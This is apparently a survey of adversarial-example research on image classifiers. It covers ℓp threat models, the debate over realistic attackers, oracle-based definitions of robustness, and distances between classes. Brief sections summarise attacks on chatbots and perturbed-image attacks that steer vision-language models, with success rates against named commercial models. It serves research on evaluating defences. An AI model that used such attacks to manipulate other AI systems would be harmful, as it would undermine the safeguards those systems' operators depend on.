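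A precise, shared bound mattered because many defences were weaker than their designers had reported. Gilmer and colleagues cite three papers that together showed this for 18 proposed defences. If each defence had used its own informal idea of a "small" change, its designers could have replied that the attacks made changes that were too large.

Worst-case search can also find rare faults that random testing would miss. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker would look for it deliberately. Proofs of robustness also need an exactly defined set of changes to cover. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attacks where they are available, but point out that a typical proof covers only a specific list of pictures.

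Their most important argument is that a generally robust model would have to resist ℓp changes anyway. They accept that resisting these changes does not imply resisting realistic attackers. But they think a model that fails against ℓp changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, so they consider the bounded problem worth solving first.

That inference depends on two conditions. First, the realistic attacker must be able to make the changes in the ball, which requires control over individual pixel values. Someone who can only put stickers on a road sign doesn't have that control. Second, the true class must stay the same, because otherwise the failure isn't genuine. This is hardly a concern with a budget of one brightness step, but someone has to check it with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST. In a related checklist item, Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to think carefully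 about any ℓp bound and to justify it.

### Who has to obey the rules?

Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty recent papers on defence that used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture, may change it by at most ε under some ℓp norm, and wins if the classifier misclassifies the result. Many of these papers presented the problem as a serious security risk. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real products or services had attackers who were limited in this way, and sorted the possible limits on an attacker into five kinds.

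| Kind of freedom | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given picture with changes that no person could detect | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given picture with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | Wearing a disguise past face-recognition cameras and human guards |
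| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Sending spam, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

Attackers may have little need to keep their changes subtle. A pirate showing a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but the audience wants the pirate to succeed and will put up with cropping, a large border or even a recording of someone's television. Spammers have no starting picture to stay close to, so they can design an image from scratch around the advertisement, as real spammers have done.

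Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing case in which an attacker's change had to be undetectable. Subtlety often helps attackers because it can delay discovery or make an attack easier to deny. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can usually try a more visible one, or start from a different picture.

An ℓp ball also does not match the set of undetectable changes. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but usually produces a large change under any ℓp norm. Gilmer and colleagues therefore object both that real attackers rarely need their changes to go unnoticed and that the norm is a poor measure of whether people would notice them.

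The most common scenario in the defence papers is an attacker who makes tiny alterations to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues respond with a photograph of a knocked-over stop sign. Knocking over a sign takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it defeats the classifier in any light and from any angle. An attacker could also put a bag over the sign or cover it with a picture of another one. Cars already have to cope with missing signs, since wind blows some down and some junctions never had one, and with pedestrians who have road signs printed on their shirts. A classifier that resists faint perturbations but misreads ordinary signs more often might make a car less safe.

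Other proposed attacks have similar problems. A driver could design a number plate that a traffic camera misreads, but the photograph would then just go to a human reviewer. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs would stop both the camera and the reviewer from reading it.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the classifier gets the picture wrong. Any classifier that makes ordinary errors is vulnerable to this, and many defences make it worse by raising the error rate. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the large network was wrong on 4.8% of unaltered test pictures after ordinary training, while the adversarially trained model was wrong on 12.7%. The attack would therefore succeed more than twice as often against the adversarially trained model.

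This is a strong objection to calling the second model "more secure" without specifying the attacker. It is a weaker objection to the model itself, which does far better when an attacker can change pixels. Which model is preferable depends on how common such attackers are.

### How far the two sides disagree

Ian Goodfellow co-wrote the gradient-sign paper, Gilmer and colleagues' critique and Carlini and colleagues' guide. In the critique, he gave an alternative view of the test set attack. He argued that an ordinary test set does not reflect the conditions a model meets in use. An attacker cares less about how many errors exist than about whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared by other models. Most undefended models misclassify a large share of the pictures produced by the gradient-sign step, even though these are a tiny fraction of all possible pictures. An attacker can exploit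 such predictable errors however rare errors are among random inputs.

Goodfellow suggested choosing between models according to the likely mix of ordinary and hostile inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce such a comparison from a paper he co-wrote. One robust model had lower ordinary accuracy than an undefended model but did much better under a bounded ℓ∞ attack. It was the better choice only if attackers using that method were present at least 7.1% of the time. A second robust model was not the best choice at any attack frequency. This is a sensible way to set out the trade-off, but the 7.1% threshold applies only if attackers respect the bound, which Gilmer and colleagues doubt.

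They also report that the ℓp perturbations in the gradient-sign paper were intended as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and whose solution might carry over to harder problems. They thought this hope had failed by 2018, since the best methods optimised the ℓp score directly and did not seem to help under other threat models. When they altered only the background of MNIST digits, with no limit on the size of the change, Mądry and colleagues' model had a robust accuracy of 0%.

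The problem also turned out to be hard to evaluate. Finding the exact robust accuracy under an ℓp bound is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently for every network. Gilmer and colleagues blame this for the cycle of published defences and later refutations.

The next year, Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, conceded much of this. They call the ℓp threat model "highly limited" and cite Gilmer and colleagues on its mismatch with real threats, but defend its use because its exact definition allows principled work. They claim only that a defence's failure inside the ball carries over to other attacks, not that its success does, so the background experiment does not contradict them. The remaining disagreement is largely about where researchers should put their effort.

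Researchers also agree that not all of this work needs to assume an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues exempt studies that use perturbations to improve generalisation or to imitate biological vision. They note that Szegedy and colleagues' original discovery had no security motive, and that errors found by an attack are still worth removing where possible. Goodfellow adds in a footnote that basic research on small perturbations may later matter for security. Gilmer and colleagues recommend that researchers either model a realistic threat or present their defences as contributions to machine learning, without security claims.

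Carlini and colleagues list three motives for research on defences: to stop a real adversary, to learn how badly a system could behave in an unpredictable environment, and to measure how far machines remain from human abilities. The objection that an attacker could just knock over a stop sign is a good reply to someone with the first motive, but it has little bearing on the other two. A researcher testing whether a network recognises digits as people do can learn something from a faint pattern that makes it read a "3" as an "8", even if no criminal would ever use the pattern.

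Researchers still need an oracle when they set the attacker aside, because measuring the gap between people and machines requires knowing how people perform on the same pictures. Carlini and colleagues call the gap in robustness "astonishingly large", because an attacker can reduce a model that outperforms people on ordinary pictures to random guessing. That comparison is convincing when the perturbation is invisible, because people would answer as they did before. At larger budgets, the comparison assumes a level of human accuracy that researchers should measure. Carlini and colleagues mention evidence that some adversarial pictures can fool people who have little time to look.

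### Attacks on language models have no comparable bound

Research on large language models has made norm bounds look better. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that adversarial machine learning has moved to problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. They call robustness to ℓp-bounded changes a "toy" problem and say that it remains largely unsolved. They worry that the field, after making so little progress on a well-defined problem, has now taken on problems where it can hardly measure progress.

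For an image, ε = 8/255 determines exactly which changes are allowed, and the image's existing label determines whether an attack worked. A typical attack on a chatbot has no such limit or label. Someone trying to make a chatbot give dangerous instructions may write any message, so there is no original to stay close to. Even if there were, counting changed words would be a poor measure of how large the change was, since adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Success is also harder to establish, because a reply may be evasive, partly harmful or wrong, and a person or another model has to decide which. Two research groups with different judges can report different success rates for the same replies.

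In Gilmer and colleagues' scheme, this attacker has almost complete freedom, which makes the threat far more realistic than one limited by an ℓp bound. But the measurement is less exact, because evaluators must consult the oracle again for every reply.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that misaligned research objectives held back work on robustness for a decade, and that later evaluations showed most of its apparent advances were flawed. They fear that language-model research will repeat the pattern with worse consequences. They propose splitting the problem into smaller parts with goals that different groups can measure, reproduce and compare. A norm bound has those qualities, but they weren't enough for image defences, because researchers who specified an exact ε still tested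 their defences with weak attacks.

### Bounded pictures shown to vision-language models

Norm bounds are still used in one part of language-model research, the study of vision-language models, which take a picture together with a written question or instruction and reply in text. The picture is a list of numbers, so a norm can still limit how much an attacker changes it. The correct answer is less simple, because it depends on the question and can be phrased in many ways.

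Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, used the familiar ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 to study whether altering a picture could distort a model's confidence without changing its answer. The answer counted as unchanged only if the model's reply matched the original exactly, which a computer can check. A judge model separately decided whether the reply was correct, agreeing with people on 99.0% of a sample of 300 items, and the researchers kept those verdicts fixed when they altered the pictures.

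That second step extends the label-preservation assumption to questions about a picture. It assumes that the correct answer to the question is the same for x and x + δ. At 8/255 this seems safe if the question is whether a photograph contains a dog. It is less certain if the question is about faint lettering in the background, because a small change in contrast might determine whether a person can read the word.

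Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, scored attacks without using the original label. They altered a picture so that a model would describe a different picture chosen in advance. Their main budget was 16/255 under ℓ∞, twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget and four times the ImageNet one. A judge model assessed whether each reply matched the target, and a second score used keywords that people had written. By the judge model's assessment, the attack succeeded on 60% of 100 picture pairs for GPT-6 Astra and 97% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, two commercial models. At 4/255, every attack of this type that they tested remained weak on GPT-6 Astra.

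These scores show that the reply describes the target, but the reply is a mistake only if the altered picture still shows what it showed before. If the changes had made the target visible to people, a model that described it would be correct, and the attack would still be scored as a success. Zhao and colleagues rely on the ℓ∞ budget to rule this out, supported by what they call a small human study.

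## How does the definition of robustness change when the oracle is left out?

Researchers decide whether a perturbation has fooled a classifier by comparing its prediction on the changed picture, x + δ, with a reference answer. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three reference answers in earlier work: the prediction on the original picture, the true class of the original picture, and the true class of the changed picture. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compared the two definitions that refer to a true class and gave them different names. In the table, f is the classifier and O is the oracle.

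| Definition | f fails on x if some allowed δ gives | Diochnos and colleagues' name | Gourdeau and colleagues' name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-change | f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) | prediction change | none |
| Original-label | f(x + δ) ≠ O(x) | corrupted instance | constant in the ball |
| Oracle | f(x + δ) ≠ O(x + δ) | error region | exact in the ball |

Under each definition, robust accuracy is the share of test pictures on which f does not fail. Prediction-change robustness needs no labels at all, so a classifier that answers "cat" to every picture gets a perfect score. Original-label robustness, which benchmarks report, needs only the labels already on file. Oracle robustness needs the true class of every picture in the ball. (These formal papers assume that every input has a class. For real pictures, Tramèr and colleagues' exception for inputs without a class still applies.)

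Diochnos and colleagues show that all three definitions agree if the classifier is right about every original picture and the label-preservation assumption, which they call "truth proximity", holds. That assumption alone makes the original-label and oracle definitions agree, even if the classifier misclassifies some original pictures.

No definition of robustness is universally accepted, as *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes. The original-label definition remains common in both theory and benchmarks, and *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) starts from it.

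### A perfect classifier with a score of 90%

Suppose each input is a number x, equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 1, and its true class is its sign. The attacker may move x by up to ε = 0.1. A perfect classifier labels x "positive" above zero and "negative" below it.

If x is 0.04, the attacker can move it to −0.03, and the perfect classifier correctly outputs "negative". The original-label definition counts this as a failure because the original label is "positive". The same can happen to any x between −0.1 and 0.1, which is a tenth of the range. The perfect classifier therefore has an original-label robust accuracy of 90%, although its oracle robust accuracy is 100%. The table compares it with three worse classifiers.

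| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Prediction-change | Original-label | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at 0 (perfect) | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Switches at 0.05 | 97.5% | 90% | 90% | 87.5% |
| Switches at 0.1 | 95% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Always "positive" | 50% | 100% | 50% | 45% |

The original-label score is the same for the perfect classifier, which switches at 0, and for one that switches at 0.1 and mislabels 5% of ordinary inputs. Moving the switching point exposes more positive inputs to attack but protects an equal number of negative ones.

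The oracle score is also sensitive to small errors in where a classifier places the border. A classifier that switches at 0.001 instead of 0 is wrong only about numbers between 0 and 0.001, but an attacker can move just over 10% of inputs into that gap. Its oracle robust accuracy is 89.95%, while a classifier that switches at 0 scores 100%. No trained model will match the oracle's border exactly, so even a very good model will do badly near a border under either definition.

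### How far apart can the two scores be?

Let q be the share of test pictures whose ball contains at least one picture to which the oracle does not give the original label. For every other test picture, O(x + δ) equals the original label y throughout the ball. Requiring f(x + δ) = y is then the same as requiring f(x + δ) = O(x + δ), so the classifier either passes both tests or fails both. The two scores can differ only on the remaining pictures, and therefore

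|original-label robust accuracy − oracle robust accuracy| ≤ q.

If a model has an original-label robust accuracy of 60% and q is 4%, its oracle robust accuracy lies between 56% and 64%. The value of q depends on the test pictures, the norm and ε, but not on the model. It equals the original-label failure rate of a perfect classifier, which was 10% in the earlier example. Estimating q for real pictures requires human judges.

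A classifier can pass the original-label test and fail the test that uses the oracle, or the reverse. Suppose the ball around a 3 contains a picture that people read as an 8. A classifier that answers "3" throughout the ball passes only the original-label test, while one that answers "8" for that picture and is right about all the others passes only the oracle test. No classifier can pass both, because they require different answers for that picture. If the ball instead contains only 3s and pictures that show no digit, a classifier that always answers "3" passes both tests, while one that changes its answer only on the unreadable pictures passes the oracle test but fails the original-label test.

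Both kinds of error can be as large as q. Suppose that, in the one-dimensional example, 80% of the inputs are instead spread evenly between −1 and −0.2 and 20% are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. The true class is still the sign and ε is still 0.1. The oracle's answer can now change only for inputs between 0 and 0.1, so q is again 10%. The perfect classifier scores 90% on original labels and 100% against the oracle. A classifier that switches at −0.1 scores 100% on original labels and 90% against the oracle. It makes no mistakes on unperturbed inputs, because none fall between −0.2 and 0, but it wrongly answers "positive" for numbers between −0.1 and 0.

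The worse classifier therefore scores ten points higher on the original labels, even though it scores ten points lower on the oracle's labels. More generally, a lead of less than 2q on the original labels does not establish which model agrees better with the oracle.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, proved a more general version of this bound. Their theorem covers any measure of distance between a model's answer and the true one that obeys the triangle inequality. If the distance is 0 for matching labels and 1 for different ones, and every input has a definite class, the theorem says that

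|original-label failure rate − q| ≤ oracle failure rate ≤ original-label failure rate + q.

The left-hand side implies that a model whose failure rate on the original-label test is below q must fail the oracle test on some pictures. If q is 5% and the model fails the original-label test on 2% of pictures, it must fail the oracle test on at least 3%. If it never failed the original-label test, it would fail the oracle test on exactly 5%.

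### When a constant answer beats the truth

Gourdeau and colleagues work with lists of zeros and ones, where the attacker may flip a limited number of entries. Suppose the true rule gives "yes" only if the first three entries are all 1, and the attacker may flip one entry. Those three entries have eight equally likely combinations. The "yes" combination becomes a "no" if the attacker flips any of the three. Three others contain exactly one zero, and flipping it produces a "yes". The true rule therefore fails the original-label test on four of the eight combinations, or 50%. A classifier that always answers "no" fails only on the "yes" combination, or 12.5%.

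*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a thesis that develops this work, proves that for every rule of this type, always answering "no" beats the true rule when all inputs are equally likely. It also describes how, once the budget grows enough for the attacker to reach every input, a constant classifier has the lowest original-label failure rate. Under the oracle definition, the true rule is the best classifier at any budget.

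Diochnos and colleagues found that, for the same kind of rule, a definition without the oracle can also make a poor classifier look robust. Suppose the true rule requires three entries to be 1, while a learned rule requires those three and seventeen others. The seventeen unnecessary conditions make the learned rule's prediction harder to change but no more accurate. By the paper's formula, an attacker has to flip ten entries on average to change the prediction, but never needs more than four flips to reach an input that the learned rule gets wrong.

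These examples are artificial, and a single flipped entry is a large change when only three entries matter. But they prove that the original-label definition favours correct predictions only when the true class does not change inside the balls.

Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the oracle definition but accept that it has a drawback of its own. Suppose the first two entries are always equal in the training data, and the true rule could be to copy either the first entry or the second. A learner cannot tell which rule is true from any amount of such data, and ordinary accuracy is the same under both. But flipping either entry makes the rules disagree, so any classifier must disagree with at least one of them somewhere in every ball. Any classifier's oracle failure rate is therefore at least 50% under one of the two rules.

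They extend this argument to show that, if the data may follow any distribution, only trivial sets of possible rules are learnable from random examples in the oracle sense. The 2023 thesis contrasts this with earlier work that guarantees learning under the original-label definition for any distribution, provided some classifier can satisfy the definition perfectly. Reusing the original label thus avoids having to ask people for new labels and also supplies labels for parts of the input space that the data don't cover, but it doesn't guarantee that those labels are correct.

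*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) suggests a compromise in which the radius of required robustness adapts to the margins between the classes. In the one-dimensional example, the prediction for an input at 0.04 would need to be stable only within 0.04, and the perfect classifier would pass everywhere. Choosing these radii for images would again require knowing where the classes change.

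### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Adversarially trained models usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures, as Mądry and colleagues' did on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, measured this with a training method called TRADES. Its loss rewards the correct label on the original picture x and, without using a label, penalises any difference between the predictions on x and on x + δ. A weight sets the balance between the first term, which trains for accuracy, and the second, which trains for prediction-change robustness.

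On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, raising the weight on stability from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy, measured against the original labels, from 26.5% to 50.6%, but reduced ordinary accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, robust accuracy rose from 91.1% to 95.7% and ordinary accuracy barely changed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the task being easier.

They also give a theoretical example in which the conflict is total. The line from 0 to 1 is divided into short intervals of width ε, alternately labeled negative and positive. A perfect classifier labels every unperturbed input correctly, but an attacker can always move an input into the next interval, so the classifier's original-label robust accuracy is 0%. A classifier that always answers "positive" scores 50% on both ordinary accuracy and original-label robust accuracy.

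The true class changes inside every ball here, so q is 100% and the original-label scores place no limit on the oracle scores. If each changed input is scored against its own true class, the perfect classifier has a robust accuracy of 100% and the constant one has 0%. The example is a valid proof about the original-label definition, but it is no reason to think that agreeing with the oracle everywhere reduces accuracy.

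Suggala, Prasad and colleagues made this objection in general terms in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018). Their definition counts a perturbation as adversarial only if f classifies x correctly, the oracle gives x and x + δ the same class, and f gives them different classes. They then considered classifiers that minimise a weighted sum of ordinary error and this adversarial error. If the oracle is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it always gives the most probable label and so makes the fewest possible ordinary errors, every such classifier is also Bayes-optimal, so giving robustness more weight does not make the best classifier less accurate.

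Suggala and colleagues proved matching results for the original-label definition. There is again no trade-off if some Bayes-optimal classifier gives the same answer throughout every ball, except for balls whose total probability is zero. In the notation used here, this condition is q = 0 with that classifier as the oracle. If no Bayes-optimal classifier meets the condition, a large enough weight on robustness lowers accuracy. They illustrated this with two square clusters of points that a classifier could separate with a margin of 1. The ordinary error of their trained classifiers stayed at its minimum of 30% for every ε up to 1, and could rise only for larger ε.

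Their definition removes only one of the two errors described above. It no longer penalises a classifier for following a real change of class, but it also excludes such changes from the attack, so a classifier that ignores them is not penalised either. In the example with a gap in the inputs, the classifier that switches at −0.1 has no adversarial error under this definition, although it calls some negative numbers positive, which the oracle definition counts as errors.

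Pang and colleagues also fault the definition of robustness. Under it, the true label probabilities are not optimally robust when measured against themselves, which they call a paradox. Original-label training pushes a model towards the same probabilities throughout the ball, even where the true ones change. Their alternative, SCORE, compares the model's probabilities at x + δ with the true probabilities at the same point. In a one-dimensional test with known probabilities, a small network trained in the usual way learned too smooth a curve, while one trained with SCORE came close to the true curve. In a related test, training on the original-label error at first reduced the SCORE error too. Past a certain point, the SCORE error rose while the original-label error kept falling, as their theorem had predicted.

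For real pictures, nobody knows the true probabilities at x + δ. The data may not define them, since adversarial pictures might never arise in natural data, as Tramèr and colleagues observe. Pang and colleagues therefore went back to the original label and used their bound to justify training with squared error instead of the usual loss. The resulting models ranked near the top of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores robust models with AutoAttack. This is good evidence for squared error as a training loss but weak evidence for their account of the trade-off, because AutoAttack also checks predictions against the original label.

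### What remains when the oracle is kept

A changed definition can explain a loss of accuracy only to the extent that true classes change within the budget. The loss of almost ten points on CIFAR-10 occurred at a budget of about eight brightness steps, which few people would expect to turn a photograph of a ship into one of a dog. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the classes in real image datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They attribute the loss to training methods that either fail to make the model smooth enough or generalise poorly. If they are right, today's models do trade accuracy for robustness at this budget, but the trade-off is not inevitable.

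Ordinary training can also be insufficient when the definition of robustness includes the oracle. Suggala and colleagues construct a problem in which only a few input features determine the most probable class. A linear classifier can put tiny weights on many irrelevant features and still come within two percentage points of the best possible error. But an attacker who shifts every irrelevant feature slightly can change the prediction on at least 95% of inputs. The oracle ignores those features, so each of these changes is a mistake. A classifier that is both accurate and robust exists for this problem. Ordinary accuracy barely distinguishes it from the fragile one, but adversarial training can distinguish the two.

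A deeper conflict arises if the labels contain information that the oracle does not use. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known proof of a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but what the proof implies depends on who the oracle is. In the paper's model, each input has one clear feature, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the label 95% of the time. Each input also has a large number d of faint features, which are mostly noise with a standard deviation of 1, but whose means are shifted by a small amount η towards the label.

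Averaging 10,000 faint features with η = 0.03 cancels most of the noise and gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can turn each shift of +0.03 into −0.03. The average then points to the wrong label, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls below 1%. The change is too small to flip the clear feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature scores 95% with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy on this data has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with at least 96% has at most 76%.

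Suppose first that the oracle is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which relies mainly on the faint features. The attack then changes the oracle's answer for almost every input, so q is close to 100%, and a classifier whose answers change in the same way is correct. The trade-off arises because its answers are compared with labels that no longer apply.

Suppose the oracle is a person who can see only the clear feature. The attack does not change this person's answer, so a classifier misled by the faint features has made a real mistake. A classifier that agrees with the person everywhere has perfect oracle robustness but matches only 95% of the labels. No change of definition removes this loss of accuracy. Suggala and colleagues' theory allows for this case, since their result holds only if the oracle is Bayes-optimal. Otherwise, as they point out, minimizing the two terms in the weighted sum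 leads to different classifiers.

Suggala and colleagues consider a Bayes-optimal oracle a reasonable assumption because people usually supply both the labels and the standard of robustness. Tsipras and colleagues are less sure that people are the most accurate classifiers. They note that models outperform people on some benchmarks, and suggest that this may be because the models rely on brittle features that people ignore. In their experiments, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it as the training set grew. This fits the idea that brittle features are useful for accuracy, but it does not rule out a shortage of data as the cause, since robust training may need more images than the full datasets contain.

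## How far apart are the classes in pixel space?

The label-preservation assumption is a claim about distances. For an image x with true class y, Tramèr and colleagues define the class-changing distance as the size of the smallest perturbation that gives the image a different class:

ε*(x) = min ‖δ‖ over all δ for which O(x + δ) is a class other than y.

An image that belongs to none of the classes doesn't count as a change of class, so turning a 3 into an unreadable smudge doesn't affect ε*(x). The assumption holds at budget ε only if ε is smaller than ε*(x) for every test image. Strictly, every image in the ball must also stay readable, and that may fail at a shorter distance. A benchmark's shared budget is therefore limited by the image with the smallest ε*(x), which is why some researchers propose a separate budget for each image.

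One example is enough to put an upper limit on ε*(x). If someone turns a 3 into an 8 with a change of size 0.4, then ε*(x) is at most 0.4. A lower limit is much harder because it is a claim about every image in a ball, and only the oracle can confirm it. The main evidence that the usual budgets are safe is indirect and comes from the distances between labeled images.

### Distances between labelled images

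Yang and colleagues measured these distances in four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers), and Restricted ImageNet (a nine-class subset of ImageNet, with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels). For each image, they searched the whole training set for the nearest image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives the smallest distances they found.

| Dataset | Budget ε | Between two training images | Between a test and a training image | Training distance ÷ ε |
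|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget. Two of the budgets are smaller than the ones most papers use, but the distances are also more than twice the more common budgets. The ratio of distance to budget is 2.5 with 0.3 on MNIST and about 11 with 4/255 on Restricted ImageNet. The MNIST ratio drops below 2 only at larger budgets, such as the 0.4 used for the certified model that Tramèr and colleagues examined.

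Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 SVHN training images, including one that appeared twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5. They also removed three Restricted ImageNet images that each appeared once as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy ones. Removing so few images seems reasonable, but any duplicate with two different labels would have made the smallest distance between classes zero, so the minimum depends heavily on how the data are cleaned.

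### Why a wide gap allows a robust classifier

Consider a classifier that assigns each input the class of the nearest CIFAR-10 image. If we change each value in a dataset image of a ship by at most 0.031, the changed image is at most 0.031 from the original. Every image of another class was at least 0.212 from the original, so it is at least 0.181 from the changed image. The classifier therefore still chooses "ship".

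The same reasoning works whenever the classes are more than 2ε apart. The balls around differently labelled images then don't overlap, so a classifier can give every point in a ball the label of the image at its center. This classifier labels every image in the dataset correctly, and no allowed change alters its answer. In their proof, Yang and colleagues apply this rule to all the images that a data source could produce for each class.

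They also checked that neural networks can represent such a classifier. Networks trained on both the training images and the labeled test images reached robust accuracy of 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. Because the test images were used in training, these scores don't measure robustness on new images. Without the test images, their best CIFAR-10 model reached 52.3%.

A gap between classes isn't enough for a learner to label a new image correctly, either. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes how an image can be far from every other class and also far from the rest of its own class. The nearest training image might then belong to a different class.

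### What lies between the images

The classifier in the proof labels every image in the ball around a ship as "ship", regardless of how the oracle would label the other images in the ball. In the earlier one-dimensional example with a gap, the two classes were 0.2 apart, exactly 2ε, but the true border was at 0, one edge of the gap. An input at 0.01 therefore had a class-changing distance of only 0.01.

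A control experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that much of the measured gap depends little on the classes. When they gave the images random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.737 to 0.231 on MNIST and from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10, but both distances were still more than twice the budget in the table. By the same proof, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier also exists for CIFAR-10 with random labels.

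They emphasise the drop, which shows that the closest pairs of images tend to share a class. But the mean distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different label was almost the same with random labels (0.476) as with the real ones (0.479). Any 50,000 photographs with 3,072 values each are likely to be far apart in ℓ∞ distance, because a large difference in one value is enough.

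The distance between two images with different labels limits how large a perturbation budget can be before the assumption fails for at least one of them. If the images are a distance D apart, their pixel-by-pixel average is D/2 from each. The average cannot belong to both classes, so the true class must change within D/2 of at least one original. For the closest such pair of MNIST training images, D/2 is about 0.37. A budget of 0.4 must therefore break the assumption for at least one training image, however people would classify the average.

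An image's true class can change over a much smaller distance than the one separating the classes in a dataset. Tramèr and colleagues changed MNIST digits by at most 0.3 per pixel, and people agreed that some of the resulting images showed a different digit. That bound is less than half the smallest distance that Yang and colleagues found between training digits of different classes.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets, whereas their theorem covers everything the data source could produce. They reply that even if some images of different classes are very close, such images must be rare, because none appeared in the test sets. This is a good reply for new images from the same source, but an attacker's images don't come from that source. MNIST digits, for example, are centred, straightened and almost entirely black and white. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, even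 an infinitely large dataset of this kind might contain none of their altered digits.

They also see a risk in this gap. A model can ignore changes larger than ε*(x) and still fit its training data only if no two training images with different labels lie within the budget of each other. This condition holds when the gap is wide, so a model can become too stable and still fit the training data. Attacks that search for the nearest image of another class exploit this excess stability.

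### Painting over a small object

Replacing the labeled object in a photograph is another way to change its class within a short distance in pixel space. Tramèr and colleagues painted a pineapple over a goldfinch in one ImageNet photograph and a strawberry over a hermit crab in another. The changes had ℓ2 norms of 19 and 22, which are upper limits on the distance from each photograph to the nearest image of a different class.

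Tramèr and colleagues say that random noise of the same ℓ2 size, 19, is imperceptible. Spread over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture at the usual size, it comes to about 12 brightness steps per value. An ℓ2 budget of 19 allows both this noise, which shouldn't affect a classifier's label, and the change to a pineapple, which should. A model whose label stayed the same under every change of that size would label the pineapple a goldfinch.

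The ℓ2 distance of 19 is more than six times the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0, so these examples don't show that the budget is unsafe. But smaller objects can be replaced with smaller changes. The squared ℓ2 size of a change is the sum of the squared changes to each value, so replacing an object with a quarter of the area takes a change half as large in ℓ2, if the contrast is the same. A budget of 3.0 would then be enough to replace an object with about a fortieth of the goldfinch's area. Tramèr and colleagues expect the problem in any dataset that contains small objects.

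The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value, so painting over a small, distant bird changes the image by as much as painting over a near one of the same colours. An ℓ∞ limit of a few brightness steps rules out this kind of replacement unless the old and new objects already look almost alike.

The class-changing distance also depends on the direction of the change. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), a ship could pass for a car at first glance after a change with an ℓ2 size of 1.12, while a horse is still clearly a horse after a change of 1.2. These are the researchers' impressions of single images, but they illustrate why a budget that is safe for one picture may be unsafe for another.

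### A limit for every possible classifier

Measurements on datasets cover only the images that someone has collected. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, instead considered all possible images of n × n pixels. A classifier divides them into classes, and at most one class can contain more than half of them. Dai and Gifford proved that in every other class, most images have a class-changing perturbation of size

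O(n^(1/max(p,1))),

which means at most a constant times that power of n as images get larger. The theorem makes no assumption about how the classifier works, so it applies to people as well as to neural networks.

A simple example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose every pixel in a 28 × 28 image is black or white, and a classifier labels an image "dark" if fewer than 392 of its 784 pixels are white. A randomly chosen image has 392 white pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14. About 99% of the dark images therefore have at least 356 white pixels, so turning 36 more pixels white is enough to change their class. In an n × n image, the typical number of pixels that must change grows only in proportion to n, while the total number of pixels grows as n².

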